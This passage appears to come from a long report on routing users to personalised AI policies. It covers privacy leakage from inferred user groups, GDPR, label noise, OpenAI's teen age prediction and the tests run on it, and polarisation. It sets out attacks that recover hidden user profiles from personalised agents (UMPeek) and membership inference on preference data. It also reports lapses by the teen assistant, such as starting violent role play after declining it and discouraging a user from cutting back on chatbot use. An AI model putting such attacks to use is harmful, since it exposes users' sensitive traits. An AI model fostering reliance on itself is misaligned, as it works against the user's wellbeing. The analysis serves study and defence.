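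These figures probably overstate how much a model could learn about a random user. The researchers sampled forums where people were likely to reveal these attributes, and decided the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves. GPT-4 therefore matched careful human readers on attributes those readers felt fairly sure about.

A newer study has better ground truth. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users described their own demographics, then asked an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, to infer these attributes from the rest. They scored it by F1, which combines how many of a model's guesses are right with how many members of each category it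 finds, and equals 1 when every guess is correct:

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 | Always guessing the largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The model usually identified the right country or gender from only the first 5% of a user's history. Country may have been the easiest trait to identify partly because the filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so messages that named a city could have remained. Many Brazilians also revealed their country by writing in Portuguese.

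Llama 3.3 correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it recognised none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age range. In its explanations, it associated technical topics with men, fluent English with the United States, and current interests with youth. A router that worked this way would reveal the demographics of people who fit its stereotypes and misroute many of those who don't.

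For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also tested more sensitive attributes. The model scored 0.52 on voting preference and 0.71 on religion. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and in a sample with that mix, guessing "Hindu" every time would also score 0.71.

A single conversation can reveal a lot about a user if the subject is personal. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 240 users with profiles from an American health survey. They told these simulated users to keep their details private while talking to a chatbot about their difficulties. From the transcripts, GPT-5.4 made guesses about roughly 9 of 21 attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one conversation exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute,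 and longer conversations exposed only slightly more.

The simulated users disclosed about as many attributes as clients in real counselling transcripts, but often different ones. The person's level of depression came up in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones, while the person's sex came up in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often such conversations reveal a person's mental health and understates how often they reveal basic demographics.

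*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that users disclosed health information in 38,165 of about 180,000 conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Most commonly, users gave their age, gender or occupation as context for a health or fitness question.

### Why a cluster with no name can be sensitive

A developer might cluster users by the kind of feedback they like, label one group "cluster 2", and record nothing about health or politics. The label can still be evidence of either if that preference is more common among people with certain health conditions or political views.

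In a hypothetical population, 10% of users have depression, and 60% of those users want gentle feedback, which places them in group 2. Group 2 makes up 20% of all users, so 30% of its members have depression, compared with 5% of group 1. Anyone who knew these rates and saw that a user was labeled group 2 could conclude that the user was six times as likely to have depression as a member of group 1. This would be possible even if the developer didn't know about the link or intend it.

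There is evidence of such links in politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to tell Republicans from Democrats using only what they had written on subjects other than politics. Its F1 score was 0.69 on the debating site Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Posts about religion, science and health revealed more than posts about sport or music. Some of the revealing words were cultural references, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla. The Reddit users had all been popular contributors to a partisan forum, so less committed people would be harder to classify.

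Finer clusters can reveal more about a user. A group label carries one bit of information when there are two equal groups and 4.3 bits when there are 20. A user who belongs to several unusual clusters may be the only one who does, so the combination can identify them without a name.

A developer could check whether a cluster is sensitive by comparing membership in it with health, religion or politics across a sample of users. That requires collecting data the developer may have wanted to avoid, though a small group of consenting volunteers would be enough to detect a strong link.

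### What the answer gives away

The group label can leak even if nobody outside the company can read it. Suppose two colleagues paste the same draft into their own accounts, and one gets blunt feedback while the other's is gentle. If they know how the system works, each can guess how it has classified the other.

How much one response reveals depends on the KL penalty. Using the formula for the group policies, the logarithm of how much likelier group 1's policy is than group 2's to give response y is

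log(π_1(y) / π_2(y)) = (r_1(y) − r_2(y)) / β − log(Z_1 / Z_2).

In the feedback example, the two groups mirror each other, so Z_1 equals Z_2 and the last term disappears. The groups' values for the blunt response A differ by 1, so seeing it multiplies the odds that the user is in group 1 by e^(1/β). An onlooker who starts at even odds becomes 73% sure with β = 1, 88% sure with β = 0.5 and 99% sure with β = 0.2. Seeing the compromise C leaves the odds unchanged, because both groups value it equally. Under a blended policy, no response reveals the user's group, because everyone who sends the same prompt has the same probability of getting each response.

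An attacker who can send prompts through a user's account can learn much more than one who only observes. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, built an attack called UMPeek for systems that compress a user's history into a profile and keep the original records out of reach. UMPeek forms hypotheses about the user, then chooses further prompts to test them against the agent's personalised choices. It recovered more than existing attacks and still worked when the system had defences on its responses. Deleting a user's conversations and keeping only a label or vector therefore doesn't guarantee that the information stays private.

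A shared system can reveal one user's information to another without an attack. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested agents in a virtual environment where one simulated person asked about another. When an agent held both people's profiles, it mentioned something found only in the other person's profile in 45% of responses with one language model and 26% with another. When it held neither profile, the rates were 5% and 4%, because some answers matched by coincidence. Giving the agent only the questioner's profile nearly eliminated these disclosures, but in about 29% of responses it then described the questioner instead of the person asked about. The details were not necessarily private, but a family that shares one account could have both problems.

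Even the choice of model can reveal something about a user. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) examines what an observer can learn from the network traffic of language model agents. Its scoring scheme treats use of a Quran agent as direct evidence that the user is Muslim, and use of a breast cancer treatment agent as direct evidence that the user has breast cancer. If a router sent groups to separate models with recognisably different speeds or response lengths, encryption might not hide which model had answered. Adapters on a shared model would probably be harder to distinguish, though one that gives gentle feedback could still write consistently longer responses than one that gives blunt feedback.

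### What stored vectors and trained policies give away

Someone who obtained a user's stored taste vector and the reward model that uses it could predict which answers about abortion or immigration the user would favour, without the user answering any questions or knowing about it. The predictions might be poor if the training data contained nothing similar.

Group policies can also reveal who supplied their training data. A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. An attacker who shows that someone's comparisons helped train group 2's policy learns that the person took part and which group they belong to. With a blended policy, the attacker would learn only that the person took part.

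*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) developed such an attack for preference data. It found that models trained with DPO were more vulnerable than those trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, because DPO tends to fit the comparisons too closely. This is a concern for methods such as ClusterDPO. A small group's policy may be particularly exposed because fewer people's choices shape it.

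*A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attackers can infer sensitive attributes, such as medical records and location, from fine-tuned language models, a category that includes models with adapters. For agents, *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) cites an attack that recovers private information from an agent's memory through ordinary queries, and a study of how an agent's learned skills retain details of earlier interactions.

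The position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) found that only 5.8% of published work on language model privacy dealt with inferring attributes indirectly. Researchers know less about how easily someone could attack a router's vectors or group adapters than about how well those components predict preferences.

### What European law says

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most of this system. Article 4 defines *profiling* as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including personal preferences. A router that estimates an identifiable user's taste is therefore profiling that user.

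Article 9 gives extra protection to *special categories* of data. It prohibits processing that reveals someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. It also prohibits processing data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions, including explicit consent.

In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-184/20 that data can fall into these categories even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published most of the declarations online. The declarations named the person's spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation.

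The court held that data count under Article 9 even if a reader has to perform "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" to learn the sensitive fact, because a narrower reading would undermine the protection. It applied this both to data "revealing" political opinions or religion and to data "concerning" health or sex life, although the word "concerning" might suggest a more direct link.

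Companies read this as a broad ruling. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, advised that processing such data requires a legal basis under both Article 6, which covers all personal data, and Article 9. Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2022), similarly said that processing them is generally prohibited unless a further condition applies, such as explicit consent.

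A router that labelled users "probably depressed" would clearly need to satisfy Article 9, even if it had inferred this from their writing style. It is unsettled whether the same applies to a label like "cluster 2" when 30% of the cluster's members have depression. In the Lithuanian case, anyone with internet access could make a nearly certain deduction from the spouse's name, whereas a router's label may be only a weak clue and may never leave the company.

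The court didn't specify how strong a statistical link must be for data to fall under Article 9. If any link were enough, Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a great deal of everyday writing would become special category data. But developers could easily evade the protection if leaving their clusters unnamed were enough to avoid Article 9. The court wanted to keep the protection effective, so it is risky for a developer to rely on the missing names.

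Article 21 gives people a right to object to profiling when the company's legal basis is a public task or its own legitimate interests. If someone objects, the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If the profiling is for direct marketing, it must stop in every case. If the company relies on consent instead, it must let people withdraw it. Either way, a company that routes users needs a policy for those who opt out, and a blended policy would work.

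Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A router usually decides without human involvement, so the argument would be about whether its effects are significant enough. Gentler feedback on a draft seems unlikely to qualify. The case is stronger if the route determines what someone hears about a loan or an illness, or whether an adult has to prove their identity.

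Zaman and Garimella cite Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's argument that the regulation gives people rights over the data a company collects from them but hardly any protection against what the company infers. The ruling in C-184/20 weakens that argument for sensitive categories, but it gives less help to someone whom a router has only put in the wrong group when choosing a tone.

### Adding noise to the label

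A system can protect a label by deliberately making it wrong some of the time. *Differential privacy* measures how much protection this gives. A random procedure is differentially private at level ε if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy.

For a label with two values, the device can report the true value with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the other with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε). The first probability is e^ε times the second, so seeing the reported label changes an observer's odds about the user's group by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction.

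Suppose the groups are of equal size, the router would otherwise make no mistakes, and there is no KL penalty. Users who get the right policy receive 1 and the others receive 0, so the average value equals the share of true labels. It also equals how sure an onlooker can be after seeing a label:

| ε | Labels flipped | Average value, and onlooker's certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.62 |
| 0.85 | 30% | 0.70 |
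| 1 | 27% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.95 |

The break-even misrouting rate against the compromise C is 30%, so routing beats C only if ε is above log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This means a user benefits from routing only if the onlooker can correctly guess the user's group at least 70% of the time. If the compromise had a value of 0.9, ε would have to exceed 2.2.

A real router makes mistakes of its own, so it can tolerate less added noise. If it misroutes a share m of users before the noise, and the noise flips a share f of its decisions, the final error rate is m + f(1 − 2m). Keeping this rate below 30% requires an ε above 1.1 if the router's initial error rate is 10%, and above 1.6 if it is 20%.

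Small groups have to give up more privacy. In the 80/20 population, a group 2 label has to raise a user's probability of membership from 20% to the 70% threshold for serving B. That requires e^ε to be at least 9.3, so ε must be at least 2.2. For a group that makes up 1% of users, ε would have to be at least 5.4.

A noisy label can still help group 2 at stronger levels of privacy if the router accounts for the noise. With ε = 1, someone labeled group 2 has a 40% chance of belonging to group 2, so C is the best choice for them, and everyone else should get A. Group 2 then averages 0.51 and group 1 averages 0.92, and the overall average is 0.84. A blend that always gives A would average 0.80 overall and give group 2 nothing. Treating every label as correct would average only 0.73.

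The KL penalty already provides some noise of this kind. In the symmetric example, no response is more than e^(1/β) times as likely under one group's policy as under the other's, so a single response is differentially private with respect to the label at ε = 1/β. But the ε values add up over separate responses, so five responses with β = 1 could reveal as much as one with β = 0.2.

Repeated labels cause the same problem. If a device drew new noise for every session at ε = 1, an onlooker who took the majority of nine labels would identify the user's group correctly 93% of the time. Keeping one noisy label permanently avoids this, but 27% of users would get the wrong policy every time. They could correct it in the settings, but the correction would reveal their true group.

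The noise also protects only the label. If the provider stores the user's drafts, or works out the true label before flipping it, the provider still knows the user's group, though differential privacy may hide it from outsiders.

### Designs that keep less data

A developer can also reduce what it collects or how long it keeps it:

| Design | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
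| Routing on the device | The history used to infer the label | The current prompt and usually the label, if a server answers |
| Self-selection without stored history | Past conversations, and traits the user never declared | The chosen setting and the current prompt |
| Short retention | Older conversations, if someone later gains access | Recent conversations, and any label or vector that survives deletion |

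**Routing on the device.** The user's phone stores the history of their choices, estimates their group and asks the server for the corresponding policy. The provider never needs a long record of those choices, but it can see from the request which group the phone chose. The phone could hide this by requesting answers from every group's policy and showing only one. With two groups, that would roughly double the computation, and the user's next message might still reveal which answer they had read. Running the policy on the phone too would keep both the group and the prompt from the provider, but it would limit the developer to models that fit on a phone. Anyone who can unlock the phone could still read the history.

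With **self-selection**, the user picks "direct" or "gentle", and the system infers nothing. The phone or browser can store the choice and send it with each request, so the provider doesn't need to keep it. Users know what they have declared, which avoids most of the problem of unexpected inferences, though they may not know what their choice is correlated with. Routing is less accurate for people who never open the menu, who made up 70% of group 2 in the earlier example.

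Deleting conversations after a few weeks limits what a thief or a court could obtain. It does less to prevent a system from inferring users' traits, because Zaman and Garimella's model usually identified gender and country from the first 5% of a history, and the conversations studied by Wang, Keedy and colleagues averaged only 12 user messages. A short history also leaves the router with little data about each user, which is worst for members of small groups.

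Keeping the label after deleting the history would preserve the accuracy, but also the information that makes the label sensitive. Deleting the history doesn't remove the user's influence on any group policy that the developer has already trained on their comparisons. To remove that influence, the developer would have to retrain the policy without the user's data or find a reliable way to remove the data's effect from the trained model.

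## A deployed case: ChatGPT for users predicted to be under 18

When OpenAI predicts that a ChatGPT user is under 18, it switches the account to a more restricted version of the assistant called ChatGPT for Teens. This routes users by inferred group, but it only partly matches routing by preference, because the restrictions are meant to protect teenagers and apply even to those who would rather have the adult version.

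The two groups may also share one model. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by an American non-profit that studies young people and technology, describes the teen version as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate app or model. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists different model instructions for adults and teens. Of the designs described earlier, this setup is closest to one model conditioned on a group label.

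### How OpenAI sorts accounts

OpenAI announced the plan on 16 September 2025 and published its Teen Safety Blueprint, a set of principles for products that teenagers use, on 6 November. On 20 January 2026 it began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, with the EU to follow within weeks. It launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the system automatically includes anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 and anyone it estimates to be under 18. OpenAI also announced alerts to parents about eating disorders at the launch, and these followed on 10 September, according to Common Sense Media.

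OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. Neither document gives the weight of any signal or the probability at which an account changes group.

Users in the teen group see less content that depicts graphic violence, features dangerous viral challenges or promotes extreme dieting. The assistant should refuse sexual, romantic or violent role play. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the assistant is not allowed to use romantic language or terms of endearment, and that it guides users through schoolwork instead of just giving them answers. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts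 about some dangerous conversations.

If its age prediction changes, OpenAI may move an account from the adult experience to the teen one, even if the user gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. It then sends the user an email and a prompt to verify their age. For moves from the teen experience to the adult one, OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says the company will notify the user and any linked parent about a week before the protections end. OpenAI is still rolling out these automatic moves.

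How ChatGPT treats people who aren't logged in is less clear. Most of the age-prediction signals come from an account's history, which a logged-out visitor doesn't have. OpenAI's general rule is to choose the safer experience when it has incomplete information, which would suggest the teen version, but its help page on age prediction discusses only accounts. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, listed the detection of logged-out teenagers among the things outsiders didn't know.

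### Two errors with different costs

An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager loses some content and features until they prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers complained of this, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics might trigger the error. The article quotes Reddit users and gives no count, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

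A minor whom the system mistakes for an adult doesn't get the content safeguards, the limits on role play or the alerts to parents. They may also see advertising, which OpenAI doesn't currently show to teens. These errors would do more harm if OpenAI released its planned "adult mode", which would allow erotic text conversations. OpenAI postponed that mode indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

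OpenAI regards the second error as worse. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict, and says that OpenAI will default to the under-18 experience when it isn't confident about someone's age. This amounts to an asymmetric threshold like the one derived earlier for misrouting. If a minor loses nine times as much from the adult version as an adult gains from it, the system should apply the teen version whenever the probability that the user is a minor exceeds 10%.

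A cautious threshold still leaves most accounts in the adult version. Suppose 5% of the accounts registered to adults really belong to minors. With no other evidence, the probability that an account belongs to a minor is 5%, below the 10% threshold, so it stays in the adult version. But evidence only slightly more than twice as likely to come from a minor as from an adult would raise the probability to 10% and move the account. How cautious the system is in practice therefore depends on the threshold and on how common false birth dates are, and OpenAI hasn't given either number in its descriptions of age prediction.

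### The reported error rate

The only error rate in circulation is second-hand. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's summary adds the qualification "at times" and puts the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week. Keegan repeats the 12% figure in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. Neither The Decoder nor Keegan says who measured the rate, on which users or at what threshold, and the figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how the system performs now.

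Even an accurate 12% would be hard to interpret without knowing which minors it covers. If half of all under-18 users gave their real age and the system placed all of them correctly, an overall miss rate of 12% would mean that it missed 24% of the rest. If the 12% covered only minors who had registered as adults, the system would be much more accurate.

No figure is available for the other error rate, the share of adults wrongly placed in the teen version. A developer can lower either error rate by raising the other. For example, a system that put every account in the teen version would miss no minors. Adults also greatly outnumber minors, so even a small error rate affects many of them. Common Sense Media cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. If 100 million of a billion users were minors, a 12% miss rate would put 12 million minors in the adult version.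 Wrongly restricting 5% of the adults would affect 45 million people, who would make up about a third of the users in the teen version. OpenAI might accept that trade-off, but nobody outside the company can tell which one it has chosen.

### How users correct a mistake

An adult in the teen version can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID, or the user's choice of the two. In Italy it may ask for both. If the user uploads an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. According to OpenAI's help page, Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI never receives them, but it receives and stores a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

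Some users object to giving up more personal data because a system misjudged them. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Others suspected that the checks were a first step towards compulsory identification, or worried that OpenAI might train models on the images despite its denials. Deleting the data and outsourcing the check reduce the risk, but users still have to trust two companies. Users can email OpenAI to object to its use of their data for age prediction, and European law on profiling gives them the right to do so in some circumstances. The other way to avoid prediction, according to the help page, is to complete the identity check itself, if it is available for the account.

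The appeal route works best for adults mistaken for minors, the error that OpenAI considers less serious, because they have a reason to complain about the restrictions. A 15-year-old with the adult version may like it, and would have to volunteer for an age check to correct the error. A parent notified that the protections are about to end can't verify the child's age, because OpenAI allows only the account holder to do so.

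Appeals are also a poor way to measure errors. They reveal some of the adults whom the system restricted by mistake, but not those who never noticed or didn't want to show their face, and hardly any of the minors it missed. If OpenAI adjusted its threshold based on appeals alone, it would see mostly evidence that the system was too strict, and would loosen it. A random sample of users with independently checked ages would avoid this bias but would require more identity checks.

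### Testing whether minors reach the teen version

Common Sense Media published its tests on 7 October 2026. Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. OpenAI reviewed a draft of the report for factual errors. The Institute receives part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. This makes hostility to the company a less likely explanation for the report's harshness.

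One test checked whether ChatGPT would move accounts to its teen version when users seemed to be under 18. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then behaved like young adolescents for seven days, in more than 160 conversations. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* gives the total as 982 prompts. Some prompts stated outright that the user was 13. The assistant acknowledged that age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

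So the language model had the relevant fact, but the router didn't act on it. This is surprising because, under the assumptions of the earlier threshold calculation, a user's statement that they were 13 would be enough to switch the account if minors were just over twice as likely as adults to make it. OpenAI may give such statements little weight because adults also write them, for example in fiction or when asking on behalf of a child. The system may also need more than a week of activity, or may not have covered these accounts yet. Common Sense Media asked OpenAI to clarify which accounts are subject to prediction and how quickly the protections should start.

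The test can't be used to estimate an error rate, because it used only a handful of accounts and testers playing teenagers may not behave like real ones. But the result would be unlikely with a 12% miss rate. If each account had an independent 12% chance of escaping detection, three in a row would escape about once in 580 attempts. Either these accounts were unlike the ones behind the reported figure, or the figure was too low for minors who give a false age.

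### Testing the teen version itself

Most of the other tests used accounts registered to teenagers, so sorting wasn't an issue and any failures belong to the teen policy. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists went through 390 mental-health prompts in advance and decided that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Testers then ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch:

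| Response to the 201 prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The three-point fall in responses with any resource could be due to chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, and it was concentrated in a few topics. The share of responses that named a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. The assistant also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts judged that none of them needed one.

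Other protections worked. The assistant refused explicit sexual role play, declined to give a minimum calorie count to a user with signs of an eating disorder, and often gave advice that the clinical reviewers considered sound. It was less consistent about violent scenes, sometimes saying it wouldn't play one and then starting it in the next sentence. Its answers to 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up were mostly the same as before the launch. It replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" when a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much.

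The alerts to parents caused the sharpest dispute. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. Accounts the testers had used for weeks triggered four alerts in total, two of them hours or days late. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend on accumulated history.

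OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. In a statement to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it argued that most of the testing might have finished before then, which would make the findings inaccurate. Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Only the accounts linked for longer can count as evidence against the alerts once they are active, and the assessment doesn't say how many there were. OpenAI's objection doesn't apply to the hotline figures or the accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

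OpenAI and Common Sense Media also disagree about what the teen version is for. ChatGPT's Study mode is supposed to guide students with hints, and parents can set hours when new chats start in it. Testers found that a teenager could leave it by deleting a prefix from their message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. ChatGPT also offered a button marked "Show me the answer". OpenAI told Education Week that it had designed the feature to give students agency, while Common Sense Media argues that it makes cheating easy (*ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*, 2026). The button gives many teenagers what they want, so it would do well if judged by their preferences, but it might not if judged by how much they learn.

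Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Some of its comparisons are less certain than that rating. The two rounds of testing were weeks apart, so a change to the underlying model could explain part of any difference, and the testers didn't measure how closely they agreed when scoring responses. The accounts used before the launch also belonged to declared teenagers, who already had extra safeguards, so the results compare an older teen policy with a newer one. To measure what a minor loses by being treated as an adult, testers would have to send the same prompts to teen and adult accounts in the same weeks.

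The testers also detected no difference in how the assistant behaved towards 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. In the matched tests, the reading level of its crisis advice had risen from about eighth grade to nearly tenth grade, so even a 13-year-old correctly predicted to be under 18 may struggle with it.

### What carries over to routing by preference

The case shows that a developer can infer users' groups and route them to different policies on a very large consumer service, and that the problems of defaults, silent errors and appeals arise there as well as in simulations. It does not show how much users gain from a policy that matches their tastes. Nobody has published how much either group values either version, and many teenagers would presumably say that being correctly assigned made them worse off.

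Age is also easier to verify than taste. OpenAI could measure its age-prediction errors exactly by checking the passports of a sample of users. A developer predicting whether someone wants blunt feedback on a draft would have to rely on noisy evidence from what users choose and report.

Routing mistakes should be much easier to correct when users are grouped by taste rather than age. OpenAI can't let people choose the adult version of ChatGPT themselves, because the minors it wants to protect could choose it too. A user who wants blunt feedback has little reason to lie about it, and the developer has little reason to demand proof. A preference router can therefore let users change a setting with immediate effect, without a selfie or an identity document. The complaints about ChatGPT's identity checks reflect the burden of protecting a group from a policy its members might prefer, so they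 are weak evidence of how users would react to a router they could overrule.

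## Whether routing polarises more than blending

The estimates of what routing gains assumed that a response affects only the user who receives it. That assumption is weakest for political questions, because someone who changes their mind about immigration may vote and argue differently. A common worry about routing is that it will polarise people, but "polarise" can mean at least four things:

- Groups receive different answers to the same question.
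- Their attitudes move further apart.
- They dislike each other more, which political scientists call *affective polarisation*.
- They stop sharing facts, so they disagree about what happened as well as what to do.

Routing guarantees only that groups get different answers, and only to prompts on which their policies differ. Policies trained on different groups' choices between blunt and gentle feedback might still describe a tax reform in the same way. The other three effects depend on how people respond to what they read.

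*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that online political discussions became more ideologically polarised while users became less hostile. Comments probably written with a language model's help were especially likely to echo the original post's stance.

### How much a single policy already varies

A blended policy may still give users different answers when they reveal their politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. The simulated users mentioned their views on a topic in small talk, then asked the assistant for its view. Users asking about the same topic followed the same script except for the views they mentioned.

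On abortion, Timoneda scored answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma 4 never took a position. An average across all users would hide such differences, since an assistant whose answers scored 8 for liberals and 2 for conservatives would average 5, the same as one whose answers scored 5 for everyone.

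Adaptation can also spread to topics the user hasn't mentioned. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT political statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asked about unrelated topics. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to fit the politics it had inferred. Users who are all served the same policy may therefore still get different answers.

### An illustrative model of attitudes

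A simple model shows when different answers would drive attitudes apart. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose two groups hold average attitudes of −0.5 and 0.5 on some question, a gap of 1, and each exchange moves a user 10% of the way towards the position their policy takes. If G is the groups' initial gap and M is the gap between their policies, the gap after n exchanges is

M + 0.9^n × (G − M).

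After ten exchanges, 0.9^n is about 0.35. The last column of the table shows what happens if each exchange moves users only 1% of the way:

| Policies | Gap between policies | Users' gap after ten exchanges (10%) | Users' gap after ten exchanges (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central blend | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Group policies that match users' views | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group policies more extreme than their users | 1.6 | 1.39 | 1.06 |

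If each group's policy matches its users' existing views, routing leaves the groups as far apart as they were. Blending would have brought them closer together, so routing polarises more than blending but no more than having no assistant. Routing widens the original gap only if the policies are further apart than the users' views. If conversations with the assistant barely change people's views, the choice between routing and blending makes little difference.

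A blend can also narrow the gap without being central. If it takes group 1's position of 0.5, group 1 stays where it is and group 2 moves from −0.5 to 0.15. The gap falls to the same 0.35, but only because group 2 has adopted much of group 1's view.

The average gap between the groups doesn't measure how attitudes are spread within each group. Suppose attitudes in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that 16% of each group are on the other group's side of the centre. If the system routes everyone to their own group's policy, ten exchanges pull members towards their group's average, and only 0.2% remain on the other side. Under the central blend, the share stays at 16%. Routing could therefore leave few people near the centre even if the average gap stayed the same.

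Misrouting narrows the gap between groups in this model. If users reach the wrong policy in 20% of exchanges, two groups that each have their own policy end up 0.74 apart instead of 1. But this assumes that people respond equally to both policies, and they may discount one that seems to belong to the other side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found, with 2,144 participants, that language models persuade people less when they appear politically biased.

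### Why group policies might move apart

Preference training could unintentionally produce policies more extreme than their users. As in the earlier example of a blunt and a warm reply, a policy can almost always give the reply people prefer, even if they prefer it only mildly. If that reply were a one-sided account of a political question, the policy would be more one-sided than the people whose choices trained it.

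Retraining could make this worse. If the developer in the attitude model kept updating the policies so that the gap between them was always 1.6 times the users' current gap, each exchange would widen the users' gap by 6%. After ten exchanges, the users' gap would reach 1.79 instead of 1.39.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tested the training part of this process. They fine-tuned pairs of identical language models on synthetic feedback based on American survey answers. One model in each pair learned from an audience that was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. They then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

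The paired Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the average difference went in the expected partisan direction. The Qwen pairs also differed on 34–40% of questions about subjects left out of training, such as foreign policy. The other two models were less consistent on such subjects. A developer therefore can't assume that group policies will differ only on the topics used to train them.

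Törnberg and colleagues chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, not as an estimate of how divided today's audiences are. The split is more realistic for a routed system, because a router that sorted two equally large groups with 90% accuracy would produce it.

Pooling feedback across the audiences reduced the divergence. In a test on a smaller model, the pair differed on 32% of questions with separate feedback, 17% when half the feedback came from the whole population, and 4% when all of it did. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. The 4% suggests how much two models can differ by chance. Sharing data between groups would likewise keep their policies closer together, but each policy would fit its group less well.

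### Experiments with matching chatbots

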